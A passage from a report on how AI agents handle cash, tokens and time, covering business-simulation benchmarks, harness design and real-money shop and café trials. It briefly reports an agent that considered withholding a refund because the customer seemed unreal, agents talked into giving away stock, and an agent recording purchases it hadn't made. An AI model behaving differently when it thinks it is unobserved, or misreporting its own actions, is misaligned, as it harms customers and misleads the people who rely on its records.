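To test whether the scratchpad affects performance, researchers could run one model on the same seeds with and without it. They could also copy the client list from one of Claude Opus 4.6's runs into Sonnet's scratchpad at the start of the same simulated year. If Sonnet then stopped going bankrupt, the missing list was the problem, but if it still took on sixteen contracts at once, the problem was something that notes don't fix.

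### Harnesses built for programming

Chen and colleagues compared harnesses directly. Their own minimal harness gives the agent a folder, a command line and tools for reading and editing files. They also ran the two models that had earned the most with it in other harnesses: Claude Fable 5 in Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, and GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's, Codex. Both agents did worse and took significantly fewer turns per simulated day. The Decoder reports that the June version of the study found the same with Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

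Chen and colleagues suspect that the cause is the tools' built-in instructions, which are aimed at software engineering, though they couldn't inspect the tools fully. This is plausible because a good programming assistant stops once the code works, while an agent running a company always has something else to check. If it changes one price and moves on to the next week, it leaves most of the company unchecked. Agents may stop too soon even on programming work. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), which tested GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 in these tools, suggests that telling the agents not to give up early could improve their results moderately.

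However, Claude Code and Codex also differ from the minimal harness in how they manage old text and which tools they offer, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the instructions. Replacing only the instructions in Claude Code would isolate that effect.

The size of the loss is also uncertain. GPT-5.6 Sol went bankrupt in two of its three runs with the minimal harness, so one bad run in Codex would not be unusual. Comparing a single new run with the best of three old ones will make the new harness look worse three times out of four, even if the harness makes no difference. The drop in activity is harder to attribute to chance because it appeared with all four models.

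Agents sometimes do better in a more elaborate harness. In MerchantBench, the simulated online shop, GPT-5.6 Sol ended with 29% more in a harness that added memory, planning and code than in a minimal one. A business that tests a model in one harness and deploys it in another should therefore expect different results, which could be better or worse.

### A written procedure for the finance chief

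In September 2026, Lu and colleagues published a method that gives an agent a map of the task, called a Procedural Graph. Each point on the map is a tool or a decision, and each arrow is a sensible next move. Each arrow has three short texts that explain when the move applies, how to make it and what to avoid. In their example, an arrow leads from the cash forecast to a request for funds, and it applies when the projected runway falls below a safety buffer. Under the arrow's instructions, the agent should ask early, because money takes months to arrive, and avoid making a second request while one is pending.

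The harness guides the agent in three stages at every step:

1. It finds the agent's latest tool call on the map and takes the arrows that lead up to two moves ahead.
2. It sends these, with the last three steps of the agent's history, to a second copy of the same model, which writes advice for the current situation.
3. It adds the advice to the agent's prompt. The agent then chooses its own action and can ignore the advice.

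The lender's map has 11 points and 13 arrows. Lu and colleagues compared agents that used it with plain agents and with agents that received written summaries of earlier practice runs. Each version of each model played 50 test runs. All the runs reached the first crisis in month 32, so the table shows how many survived from each crisis to the start of the next, or to the end.

| Share of runs still solvent (plain / summaries / guided) | After the first crisis, at month 59 | After the second, at month 112 | After the third, at month 132 |
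|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78% / 78% / 80% | 52% / 62% / 60% | 44% / 56% / 58% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 42% / 42% / 50% | 28% / 20% / 40% | 26% / 16% / 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 38% / 38% / 54% | 8% / 24% / 46% | 6% / 22% / 34% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0% / 10% / 14% | 0% / 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% / 0% |

Across all four models, 38 of the 200 plain agents finished, compared with 47 of those with summaries and 66 of the guided ones. Much of the improvement came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, which went from three surviving runs to 17. Sonnet and Grok each gained seven surviving runs, a difference that chance alone would produce about one time in seven. Sonnet did no better with the map than with the summaries.

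In another version, agents saw similar past runs in full and finished 42 times out of 200, hardly more than the plain agents. The students in Brown, Chua and Camerer's saving game gained much more from studying earlier players' records, although their task was very different.

The logs of two runs in the same simulated world may show why summaries helped less than the map. In one, Grok 4.1 Fast with summaries detected in month 29 that its runway had shrunk to four months. It then entered "18" in a request for $18 million, and kept sending requests while an earlier one was pending. In the other, the guided Grok requested money in month 27 and received $28.8 million in month 30, which brought its cash to $47.6 million. It immediately requested another $50 million, waited for the outcome and survived to the end. Lu and colleagues caution that one such comparison doesn't show how common each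 behaviour is.

They also conclude that asking for money before a crisis is associated with survival in all four models. The timing seems to matter more than the total raised. Guided Sonnet raised $130 million on average, less than the plain version's $152 million, but survived slightly more often. Its average score was also lower, $70 million against $79 million, perhaps because the scoring counts money raised as success.

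### A procedure that the model wrote

Gemini 3.5 Flash never finished a run in that comparison, even with the map. In the separate experiment, Lu and colleagues had the model write its own map, starting from one with nothing between "start" and "end". In each of ten rounds, the model played 20 practice runs, compared the better ones with the worse ones and proposed changes to the map. The software kept a change only if survival in 20 other runs didn't fall, and it showed the model the rejected changes to keep it from proposing them again.

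All 20 practice runs in the first round ended in bankruptcy, after 33 months on average. The model used those failures to write a monthly routine: check the cash, forecast it, save a note, check the market and then decide whether to raise money. With this routine, it survived 14 of 20 test runs.

In the second round, the model added a step for reading its notes at the start of each month. The model and the task stayed the same, so this is close to the experiment needed to test the YC-Bench finding. The number of runs that survived rose from 9 to 16 among the 20 used for checking changes, but only from 14 to 16 in the test runs. Reading the notes probably helped, but 20 runs are too few to say how much.

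The third round's change let cash fall further before the agent asked for money. Survival dropped from 16 runs to 13, so the software rejected the change. The drop fits the earlier calculation that an agent must ask while it can still pay its bills for the whole waiting period, although a difference of three runs could also be chance. A later round removed the option of doing nothing for a month. The agent survived 17 of 20 runs with the final map and none of the 20 plain runs. The guided agent raised $82 million on average and made about three queries a month, down from almost 19.

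The same model failed every time with one map and usually succeeded with another. A map can also make an agent perform worse. On a test of following instructions through long conversations, a map written by experts cut Gemini 3.5 Flash's success rate from 87.5% to 58.9%. Revising the map once without a check lowered the rate to 53.6%, while revising it repeatedly with checks raised it to 92.9%. Showing the agent too much of a map can hurt too. On simulated household chores, the model succeeded 73% of the time with no map, 54% with advice based on the whole map and 82% with advice based on the nearby part.

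### Fixed limits and separate forecasts

A fixed limit is simpler than a map because the agent can't ignore it. The best evidence for fixed limits is the ordering budget in the beer game, which cut costs because the agents tended to order too much. A limit wouldn't help a finance chief who never asks for money, and it would probably hurt a start-up that already spends too little on its product.

CEO-Bench's simple rule included a cash floor, but its balance never fell that low, so its success is evidence for steady spending, not for the floor. Chen and colleagues could test the floor by adding it to GPT-5.6 Sol, whose two failed runs both went bankrupt around day 190. A floor that prevented those bankruptcies might also have prevented the early spending behind its one good run.

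Splitting the forecast from the decision helped with the clothing orders described earlier, where Gemini 3 Flash made the forecast and a formula chose the order. In the lender simulation, a tool makes the forecast and the agent makes the decision. The agent also supplies the tool's assumptions, so Qwen3.5-397B could keep forecasting growth while its loan portfolio shrank. A forecasting program protects an agent only if its assumptions come from the accounts and a bad forecast leads to action.

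### Whether the procedure supplies the judgement

One could object that these experiments don't show that the agents can manage money, because the procedure makes the decision being tested. The hard part of the finance chief's job is deciding to raise money while the bank balance still looks healthy. If the procedure already includes an instruction to raise money each month, the agent has little left to decide except the amount.

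The objection is right about what the guided scores measure, but it applies less to the map that Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote. The model inferred from its own bankruptcies, without being told, that it should raise money early, so it could find a good policy with hindsight even though it didn't find one during a run. The researchers' instructions may have given it a small hint, since they mention a start-of-month step and a capital decision as examples, and both appear on the finished map.

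The model also had far more practice than any real finance chief, since the method used about 400 simulated companies over ten rounds, half for practice and half for checking changes. The test runs had new random seeds but the same schedule of crises, so the map may partly reflect the timing of crises in this simulator. In month 30, two months before the first crisis, the guided Grok wrote of a "projected contraction". It may have taken this from a cash forecast, or from advice based on earlier runs with the same crisis. Testing the map with crises at different times, or on a different kind of business, would show how much of the skill is general. Lu and colleagues leave transfer to other models and tools for future work.

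In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training strengthens the choices that led to good scores. Lu and colleagues cite a method in which a model reflects on an attempt, tries again and is then trained to keep the improvement. Unlike a map, the improvement becomes part of the model, so the model needs no extra advice at each step. But training raises the same problem, because a model trained on one simulated lender could simply learn that lender's crises. To show better judgement about money, it would have to do better in businesses with other rules and payback delays, and beat a model without this training that has a good written procedure.

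Models perform very differently in the same harness. The four plain agents in the lender simulation shared one harness, and their survival rates ranged from 0% to 44%. In CEO-Bench's minimal harness, Claude Opus 4.7's best run ended with about $71,000, while the best run of its successor, Opus 4.8, ended with $2.4 million. Much of the weakness therefore comes from the model, although developers change too much between versions for anyone to tell which part of the training made the difference.

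How much of a failure is due to the agent's setup, rather than the model itself, depends on the type of failure. Gemini 3.5 Flash could already check its cash, run a forecast and request funds, and needed only a routine connecting these steps. A company that knew its own lead times and bills could write that routine in an afternoon. Missing knowledge of the business is harder to supply. CEO-Bench's agents could not learn from any general procedure which customers would pay or how fast competitors would improve, so they had to spend money to find out.

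## How agents spend their own tokens, tool calls and time

Every check, forecast and experiment that an agent runs uses tokens, tool calls and time, which cost money. Simulating a year of GPT-6 Astra running a vending machine business cost $810, more than the $500 the business started with. An agent therefore has to manage these resources as well as its cash, and they can run out before the cash does.

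### What limits an agent, and what it can see

Each model has a fixed context window. According to Anthropic's documentation page *Context windows*, a request longer than the window produces an error, and an answer that reaches the end of the window stops there. Harnesses and providers can add other limits, based on the tokens used in a whole task, the number of tool calls (such as the simulated lender's 20 queries a month), the time taken or the total bill.

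Some of these caps are only advisory. Anthropic's *Task budgets*, for example, describes a token allowance with a countdown that the model can see and use to finish its work before the tokens run out. *Budgets* (Avilla, 2026) instead describes an enforced dollar cap that pauses the agent when its spending reaches the limit.

Agents can exceed even enforced caps. *Token Budgets* (2026) catalogues 63 cases of agents overrunning their budgets. It also tested a cap that checks the bill after each call, and found that spending overshoots the cap by the cost of the call that exceeds it. For example, an agent that has spent $4.99 of $5.00 can still make an 80-cent call. Docker, whose software runs agents, warns that its counters reset to zero when the server restarts.

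Later calls tend to cost more than early ones because the model usually rereads the whole history on every turn. If each turn adds 2,000 tokens, the fiftieth turn reads 100,000, and all 50 turns together read about 2.5 million. Doubling the number of turns to 100 roughly quadruples the total, to about 10 million. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, found that this rereading was the largest cost at every stage of Claude Sonnet 4.5's programming tasks, even though providers charge much less for text the model has already processed.

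Models are poor at judging how much they have used. *Context Language Models* (2026) asked several models to estimate a text's length, and for longer texts they tended to give the same few figures, such as 6,200 or 9,800 tokens. Their estimates improved when the text included a token count, especially near the question. A model also has no clock, so it can keep to a deadline only if the harness shows it the time.

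The information a model gets about its budget therefore depends on the software around it. In June 2026, Anthropic's service automatically gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, 4.6 and 5 and Haiku 4.5 the total size of their context window at the start and a count of the remaining tokens after every tool call. Newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, got no such count unless the developer set a task budget.

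A harness can also give the model the figures it needs to calculate its remaining budget. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) gives an agent 500 questions and a shared budget of $10,000 for web searches. One version states how many searches are left, and another gives only the price per search and the number already made. At $100 a search, an agent that has made 40 searches must then work out that it has 60 left for the remaining questions. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) tells the agent after every step how many tokens are left and has it state how many the next step will use.

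### What a running display changes

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, tested whether agents make good use of a larger allowance. Their agents answered difficult questions by searching the web and opening pages, with a separate limit on each. In some runs, the harness also displayed the calls used and remaining after every step. These are Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 such questions:

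| Limit on each tool | Correct answers | Searches per question | Pages opened | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, no display | 10.3% | 7.9 | 0.6 | 5.2¢ |
| 30, no display | 10.5% | 13.8 | 1.3 | 8.0¢ |
| 100, no display | 12.6% | 14.2 | 1.4 | 9.9¢ |
| 10, with display | 12.8% | 8.5 | 1.1 | 6.8¢ |

Raising the search limit tenfold added only 2.3 percentage points, mainly because the agent didn't use the extra searches. With 100 searches allowed, it made about 14 and then answered or gave up. It reached a limit of 50 on fewer than 1% of questions.

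With the display and a limit of 10 calls, the agent did as well as it had with a limit of 100 and no display. Liu and colleagues point out that this cut the cost by 31%. At a limit of 10, however, adding the display raised the cost by 31%, partly because the agent opened more pages. At a limit of 100, the display improved accuracy by between 1 and 2.6 points in all nine combinations of three models and three sets of questions. Any single gain this small could be due to chance, but chance probably doesn't explain gains in all nine.

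The display had a much larger effect on programming. Gemini 3 Flash attempted 500 software repairs with at most 50 commands each. It completed 36.8% without the display and 55.4% with it, using almost the same number of commands at the same cost. Without the display, allowing ten more commands per repair raised its success rate to 53.2%. The average run used 46 of its 50 commands, so many runs were probably cut off close to a solution. By contrast, the agent in the web test usually stopped with most of its allowance left.

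Some of the display's effect may come from the advice that accompanied it. Liu and colleagues also advised the agent on how to behave at different budget levels and told it to make the best use of its resources. In a customer-service test without the display, raising the limit from 30 to 50 calls made no difference because the agent averaged fewer than seven. Yet at a limit of 50, adding the display and advice raised its success rate from 59% to 63%. The limit can't have been holding the agent back, so the advice may have helped. Testing the display without the advice would separate their effects.

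A more elaborate harness improved results further. It had Gemini 2.5 Pro plan its searches and check each answer against the question, then try again while calls remained. With a budget of 100 calls per tool, accuracy on BrowseComp rose from 12.6% to 24.6%. When the agent stopped at the first answer that passed its check, accuracy was 18.7%, so about half of the gain came from using the leftover budget.

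### Running out without warning, and stopping too soon

An agent that runs out of tokens, tool calls or time without warning loses work it could have handed in, while one that stops too soon wastes part of its allowance. Showing the agent how much it has left can help with both problems, but it may also react badly to seeing its limit approach.

Cognition, which makes the programming agent Devin, reported in *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (September 2025) that the model took shortcuts or left tasks unfinished when it estimated that its context window was nearly full, even with plenty of room left. It consistently underestimated its remaining tokens and gave very precise wrong figures. Developers call this "context anxiety", though the term refers to the behaviour and not to a feeling.

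Instructions at the start of the prompt didn't stop it, so Cognition repeated them at the end. Cognition also found that the model behaved normally when it had a million-token window but the harness stopped it at 200,000. Anthropic's service gives this model the size of its window, so the larger figure probably made the difference. The service also reports the remaining tokens after each tool call, so an accurate count evidently doesn't always prevent the error.

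Anthropic later confirmed that Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up work early. Summarising the history didn't fix this, so Anthropic's harness had to clear the context window completely and start a fresh agent with a handover note. The problem was largely gone in Claude Opus 4.5, and Anthropic removed the resets. The engineers reported these observations without rates, so they don't show how common the problem was.

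Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context*, measured it in six models on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the number of moves roughly doubles with each extra disk. All the puzzles fitted within the models' limits. The table shows how many of each model's failures came with a claim that the task was too long:

| Model | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 73% |
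| DeepSeek R1 | 66% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 42% |
| o4-mini | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5% |

Sonnet 4.5, the model that made the behaviour well known, rarely showed it on these puzzles. Models answered each puzzle in a single long response without tools, so the results may not predict how they behave after hours of work.

For a given model and number of disks, attempts that included such a claim were 15 percentage points less likely to succeed. Models that made the claim also overestimated their token use by 24%, while the others underestimated theirs by 19%. But Igbinedion and colleagues asked for the estimates after each attempt, so the estimates can't show that a wrong estimate made the model give up.

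Agents may also have been right to give up, but for the wrong reason. Igbinedion and colleagues trained a small open model on correct solutions that contained no such claims. On puzzles with seven disks, the rate of these claims fell from 63% to 34%, but the model solved only two of 30, up from one, so it must have failed most of the attempts it would previously have given up on.

The most recent comparison, *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context* (Devoto, Vem and colleagues, 2026), tested four stronger models on 90 questions that required reading long documents about American public finances. In one condition, the harness summarised the history automatically when the context window was 80% full. In the other, the model had a usage meter, received a warning near the limit, and could replace any part of its history with a summary.

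With a window of 32,000 tokens, GPT-6.1 Sol answered 56% of the questions when it managed its own history and 21% when the harness managed it. Claude Opus 5.5 used the tool in only 4% of tasks. When the warning came in a 64,000-token window, Opus usually submitted an answer, while the other models usually made room and continued. Opus also did worse when managing its own history than with automatic summaries, until the window was large enough that the method made no difference.

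Some models freed up space in their context window too early. Telling them to consider summarising only when the window was 85% full largely prevented this. Without that instruction, Kimi K3 first summarised when a 128,000-token window was 29% full, instead of 84%. With windows of that size or larger, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro then scored about eight points below the automatic method. This is the same mistake as hoarding cash, because the models gave up useful information to save space they didn't need.

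### Whether effort goes where it helps

Agents tend to use more tokens on harder tasks, but the link is weak. Bai and colleagues ran eight models on 500 software repairs that professional developers had rated for difficulty. The rank correlation between difficulty and tokens used was 0.32, where 1 would be perfect agreement. About 7% of the repairs rated as taking under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average repair rated as taking over an hour.

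That alone doesn't show poor judgement, because a task that is hard for a person may be easy for a model. Better evidence comes from 100 repairs that every model failed. The models generally used more tokens on these than on the repairs they all solved. The difference was less than half a million tokens for GPT-5 and about two million for Kimi K2. When a model attempted the same repair several times, success rose slightly from the run that used the fewest tokens to the run that used the second fewest, then levelled off. In the runs that used the most tokens, models went back to view and edit the same files far more often.

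An example shows what better allocation could gain. Suppose an agent has 100 tool calls for ten tasks. Each call has a 30% chance of solving the task if it is one of four easy ones, 5% if it is one of four medium ones, and 0.5% if it is one of two that are nearly hopeless. If q is the chance per call,

chance of solving a task with n calls = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

An equal split gives each task ten calls. The agent then has a 97% chance of solving each easy task, 40% for each medium one and 5% for each hopeless one, so it solves 5.6 tasks on average.

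To split by expected gain, the agent gives each call to the task where it adds most to the chance of success. The first call on an easy task adds 30 percentage points, but the ninth adds only 1.7, less than the 2.2 added by the seventeenth call on a medium task. The agent therefore does best with eight calls on each easy task, 17 on each medium one and none on the hopeless ones.

| How the agent divides 100 calls | Tasks solved on average |
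|---|---|
| Equally, ten per task | 5.6 |
| By expected gain, fixed in advance | 6.1 |
| By expected gain, moving on once a task is solved | 7.5 |

The last row shows the largest gain because an easy task takes only 3.3 calls on average, which leaves about 87 for the other tasks. Knowing when a task is finished helps more here than having a good plan at the start.

An agent also has to recognise hopeless tasks, and it rarely knows in advance which ones they are. If it can't tell medium tasks from hopeless ones, a task has a 56% chance of being hopeless after 20 failed calls, and the agent should switch to one it hasn't tried.

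Agents recognise too late that they are going to fail. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded five models working without a limit, then replayed each run and asked the model at every turn how much more it would need, or whether the task was impossible. In runs that eventually failed, the models still called the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. Their answers changed sharply only in the last fifth.

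Even these late warnings were useful. Stopping each run at the first "impossible" would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed runs, but would also have lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. These savings don't account for the tokens used to ask at every turn.

People have gained more from extra time than agents have, at least in a comparison with older agents. In 2024, the evaluator METR gave agents and human experts the same seven machine-learning research problems. With two hours per problem, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours, spread over several attempts, they scored about twice as high as the agents. The agents used models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the results are weak evidence of how current agents would use 32 hours. METR's better-known "time horizon"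 measures the length of tasks an agent can complete, based on how long they take a person. It doesn't measure how much the agent gains from a longer time limit.

### Predicting the bill

Bai and colleagues had each model inspect the code before starting a repair and predict how many tokens it would use. The highest correlation between predicted and actual use was 0.39, for Claude Sonnet 4.5's output tokens, so those predictions accounted for about 15% of the variation. Every model underestimated its use, especially for the text it would have to read. This may be another case of the planning fallacy.

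No forecast could be very precise, because the same model's most expensive run on a repair typically cost twice as much as its cheapest. A forecast can still identify the tasks likely to be expensive, but it is only worth making if it is cheap. GPT-5.2's predictions cost less than 6% as much as the repairs. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 spent more than twice as much on predictions as on repairs, so their forecasts could hardly have been worth the cost. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) reports that a cheap probe can predict a new programming task's cost, and that more careful task descriptions can substantially reduce the cost of some tasks.

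Forecasts made during the work also tended to be too low. In Lin and colleagues' test, all five models underestimated what they still needed more often than they overestimated it, on all four tasks. An agent that plans with such estimates therefore needs spare tokens.

### Skill with tokens and skill with money

No study has shown that agents that manage tokens well also manage money well. Lin and colleagues come closest, because one of their four tasks was a simulated warehouse in which the same five models forecast spending in dollars, time and storage space over 24 weeks. Their results allow a rough comparison of how often the actual figure fell within the range that each model predicted:

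| Model | Token forecasts (average of three tasks) | Warehouse forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35% | 17% |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 34% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 33% | 36% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18% | 50% |
| Qwen3-235B | 6% | 17% |

The correlation between the two columns is about zero. Gemini, the best forecaster in the warehouse, was second worst with tokens.

The models were more consistent at judging whether a goal was still within reach, with a correlation of 0.84 between the token tasks and the warehouse. With only five models, a correlation that strong would occur by chance about one time in 13. The correlation falls to 0.60 without Qwen, which was the worst at both.

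Forecasting what remains of a budget is only part of managing it. Lin and colleagues didn't report how much money each model made in the warehouse, so their results don't show whether the models that forecast well also made better purchases. The models' forecasts of total spending were often no better than assuming that spending would continue at its average rate so far, which is the same calculation as dividing cash by burn.

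Training results give another reason to doubt that the skill is general. Lin and colleagues trained small models to forecast their token use on one task and then tested them on another. On the second task, the models scored only 17% to 36% of what they had scored on the first. If the skill transfers this poorly between two tasks that both involve tokens, a business can't assume that an agent that manages tokens carefully will do the same with money.

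## Trials with real money

An agent that recognises a simulation may give less weight to the consequences of its actions. Petersson, co-founder of Andon Labs, told a conference in 2026 that Claude Fable had considered withholding a refund in a simulated business because the customer wasn't real. Trials with real money and real customers mostly avoid this problem. But each business runs only once, usually with people available to help, so these trials give little idea of how often an agent would succeed.

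### An office shop that sold below cost

In the first phase of Project Vend, in spring 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. The agent chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over Slack. Andon Labs' staff restocked the shop for an hourly fee and, without telling the agent, also acted as its wholesaler. Gadget Review's *Claude AI Tried Running a Shop and Failed Spectacularly* reports that the shop started with $1,000 and ended with less than $800.

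At that rate, the remaining cash would have lasted about four months. The shop's problem was selling things for less than they cost. Anthropic traces the steepest fall in the shop's value to metal cubes. An employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, others wanted one too, and the agent quoted prices without checking what the cubes would cost.

It also gave discount codes to customers who pressed for them, and offered Anthropic's employees 25% off although they made up nearly all of its customers. A discount that size can turn a profit into a loss. If the shop buys a drink for $2.40 and sells it for $3, it makes 60 cents, but at 25% off it loses 15 cents. When an employee questioned the discount, the agent agreed and announced a plan to abolish discount codes, but was offering them again within days. It also ignored an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that sells online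 for $15.

These decisions don't make sense under any attitude to risk. Anthropic suspected that Claude's training as a helpful assistant made it too willing to agree to requests, and thought that better tools and instructions would fix many of the errors.

### What checklists and a manager changed

For the second phase, later in 2025, Anthropic switched to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5, and the business expanded to four machines in San Francisco, New York and London. The agent could now always see what it had paid for each item. It could also send payment links and collect a customer's money before ordering, so the shop did not have to fund the order itself. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared.

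Anthropic says one of its most effective changes was requiring the agent to check prices and delivery times with its research tools before quoting them for a new product. The agent then quoted higher prices and longer waits, but both were more realistic. This fits Lu and colleagues' finding that a written routine helped agents in the lender simulation. However, Anthropic changed the model, tools and instructions over the same period, so the shop's accounts can't show how much this requirement contributed.

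A second agent, which acted as chief executive, helped much less. It set sales targets and had to approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. The chief executive rejected more than 100 requests for lenient treatment of customers but approved about eight times as many. In one message, it miscalculated the gap between a quarterly revenue target of $15,000 and revenue so far of $2,649.20 as $12,287.25, which is about $64 too low. Anthropic points out that the chief executive and the shopkeeper used the same underlying model and had many of the same blind spots. A third agent, which designed and sold branded clothing and other goods, did better, perhaps because it had a separate job.

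People still had to approve every purchase, stock the shelves and rescue the agents from bad deals. In one case, both the shopkeeper and the manager were ready to fix a price of $0.65 a pound for 400 pounds of onions to be bought in January. If the market price rose, the shop would pay the customer the difference. The shop was charging nothing to take that risk, and would have owed $260 if the price had doubled. An employee stopped the deal by pointing out that American law bans trading in onion futures.

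Anthropic doesn't seem to have announced an end to the project. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, quotes Petersson as saying that within six months the machine was doing so well that it became "a bit boring", and that he doubts humans could do much better. That opinion is untested, because no person ran a comparable machine, and it fits poorly with his company's estimate that a strong human strategy would earn about four times as much as the best model in its vending simulation.

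An agent's success in one office also depends on its customers. Anthropic's staff had grown tired of pressing the agent for discounts by the time the results improved. According to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), reporters in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom manipulated the agent into giving away its entire stock, and the machine went bankrupt. When about 25 Fortune journalists sent orders to another of Andon Labs' agents in 2026, it recorded purchases that it hadn't made, then bought everything the night before the goods were needed. An agent with such records would underestimate its available cash or count on stock that wasn't coming.

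By August 2025, Andon Labs had seven vending machines run by six models. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) puts their total sales, not profits, at more than $14,000.

### A café that forgot its orders

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm and put Gemini 3.1 Pro in charge, under the name Mona, with a budget of $21,000. The agent arranged electricity and internet, obtained a permit for outdoor seating, opened accounts with wholesalers and hired baristas, who made and served the food. By 12 May the café had taken $5,700 in sales and used up more than $16,000 of its budget, according to Associated Press figures cited in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026).

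The agent bought 6,000 napkins, four first-aid kits, and 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of staff. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes Andon Labs as saying that the agent also bought 120 eggs for a café without a stove and 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for sandwiches that needed fresh ones. The baristas put the oddest purchases on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame".

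Andon Labs suspects that Mona forgot earlier orders once they dropped out of its context window. Players in the beer game over-ordered similarly, but they could see their stock. Forgetting doesn't explain the eggs, because the agent needed to know about the kitchen, not its past orders.

These purchases probably account for little of the $16,000. If gloves cost 10 cents each and napkins 2 cents, the two orders would have come to $420 together. Bread may have mattered more. Ordering it is an example of the newsvendor problem, in which a seller has to choose how much perishable stock to buy before knowing the demand. On some days the agent ordered too much, and on others it ordered too late and the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu.

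An estimate of runway should also separate the cost of opening the café from the cost of running it. After about four weeks, the café had less than $5,000 of its budget left, which would have lasted less than nine days at the same rate of spending. But Andon Labs' staff hoped that much of the spending was for one-time set-up. Petersson later put the loss under Gemini at 6,000, presumably dollars, over a few months, and his chart left out fixed costs. If the café was losing $3,000 a month before fixed costs, $5,000 would last about seven weeks, or less once rent and other fixed costs were included. An agent that divided its cash by its average spending since opening would therefore have greatly underestimated how long the money would last.

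Andon Labs then replaced Gemini with GPT-5.5. The café's results seemed to improve, although its cumulative profit was still negative about a month later. Petersson warned against reading much into the comparison, because Gemini ran the café when publicity from the launch had made demand unusual. Gemini also had to learn how a new café works.

The two models made different mistakes with customers. Gemini agreed to a 99% discount when someone asked for one. GPT-5.5 was harder to manipulate, but it refused to give anything free to an influencer who offered to promote the café to 17,000 followers. Petersson thought the giveaway looked like a worthwhile investment. Nobody knows whether it would have made money, but the café risked only the cost of whatever it gave away.

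GPT-5.5 also failed to run an experiment it needed. When Andon Labs asked it to justify the café's opening hours, it analysed past sales and concluded that the hours were ideal because it had sold nothing outside them, but the café had never been open at any other time. As in the bandit tasks, it could only learn about another option by trying it. It could have opened an hour earlier for a week, which would have cost some wages.

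By November the café was still unprofitable. It made fewer than ten sales on most days, and on many of those days the agent's tokens cost at least as much as the café earned, according to Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*. Better bread orders can't make a café in that position profitable without more customers or a cheaper agent.

Curiosity about a café run by AI probably inflated the early sales. Sales of $5,700 in four weeks come to about $200 a day. To reach that with nine purchases, the average purchase would have to be $22, which is unlikely for coffee and sandwiches. Trade had probably fallen a long way since the spring. An agent that based its staffing or stock on the opening weeks would have been planning for customers who came only once.

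The café also appears to have outlasted its starting money. It had less than $5,000 left in May, which could hardly have covered six more months of losses, rent and wages, so Andon Labs has presumably put in more money or paid some of the bills. The café is therefore a useful record of how agents spend money, but a poor test of whether they can survive on a fixed budget.

### A shop with $100,000

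Andon Labs' shop in San Francisco, Andon Market, opened on 10 April 2026 with a much larger budget, $100,000 according to *World's first AI store manager*, a podcast episode from September. The agent, Luna, initially ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Andon Labs let it decide what to sell.

Luna chose a great many candles for the shop. The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026) found no price tags, prices that seemed steep even for the city, and a business that was "limping along" two weeks after opening. Shop Association's *AI Store Manager Makes Some Odd Choices* adds that Luna had neglected window displays and bought too many toilet seat covers. The shop's accounts had not recovered when Petersson described it in a talk as "not doing great". In September, Slashdot summarised a visit by the news site SFGate under a headline reporting no customers and fast losses.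 A single visit can't show how many people usually come in, but the reports all suggest that the shop was doing badly.

Set-up costs and running losses are harder to separate here than at the café. Stock and fittings are mostly paid for once, while rent and wages recur every month. Luna hired two full-time employees. If each earned $20 an hour, their wages would total about $6,900 a month, enough to use up $100,000 in a little over 14 months even without rent or stock. A shop that makes $10 on each candle would have to sell about 690 a month to cover those wages.

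Andon Labs formally employs the workers and guarantees their pay, so their income doesn't depend on Luna's budget. People also check Luna's most serious decisions. *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) reports that when Luna recommended dismissing an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, humans reviewed the decision and carried it out. Pandey also reports that agents have trouble acting without direct prompts. This is a serious weakness in a business that is losing money, because whoever runs it has to notice upcoming bills, such as rent, without being prompted.

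The agents running Andon Labs' radio stations had the opposite problem. Petersson's chart of daily income and spending shows that they spent money almost as soon as it came in, often on new songs. They could broadcast what they liked but had to run the stations as businesses, and one sold an advertising slot for $250. Petersson criticises their spending as a failure to invest for the long term. Spending quickly can be reasonable, since a station with few bills has little need of a buffer and new music may attract listeners. But an agent that never saves can't afford anything that costs more than the latest payment it received, even if the purchase would be very profitable.

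### Fifteen businesses in 77 hours

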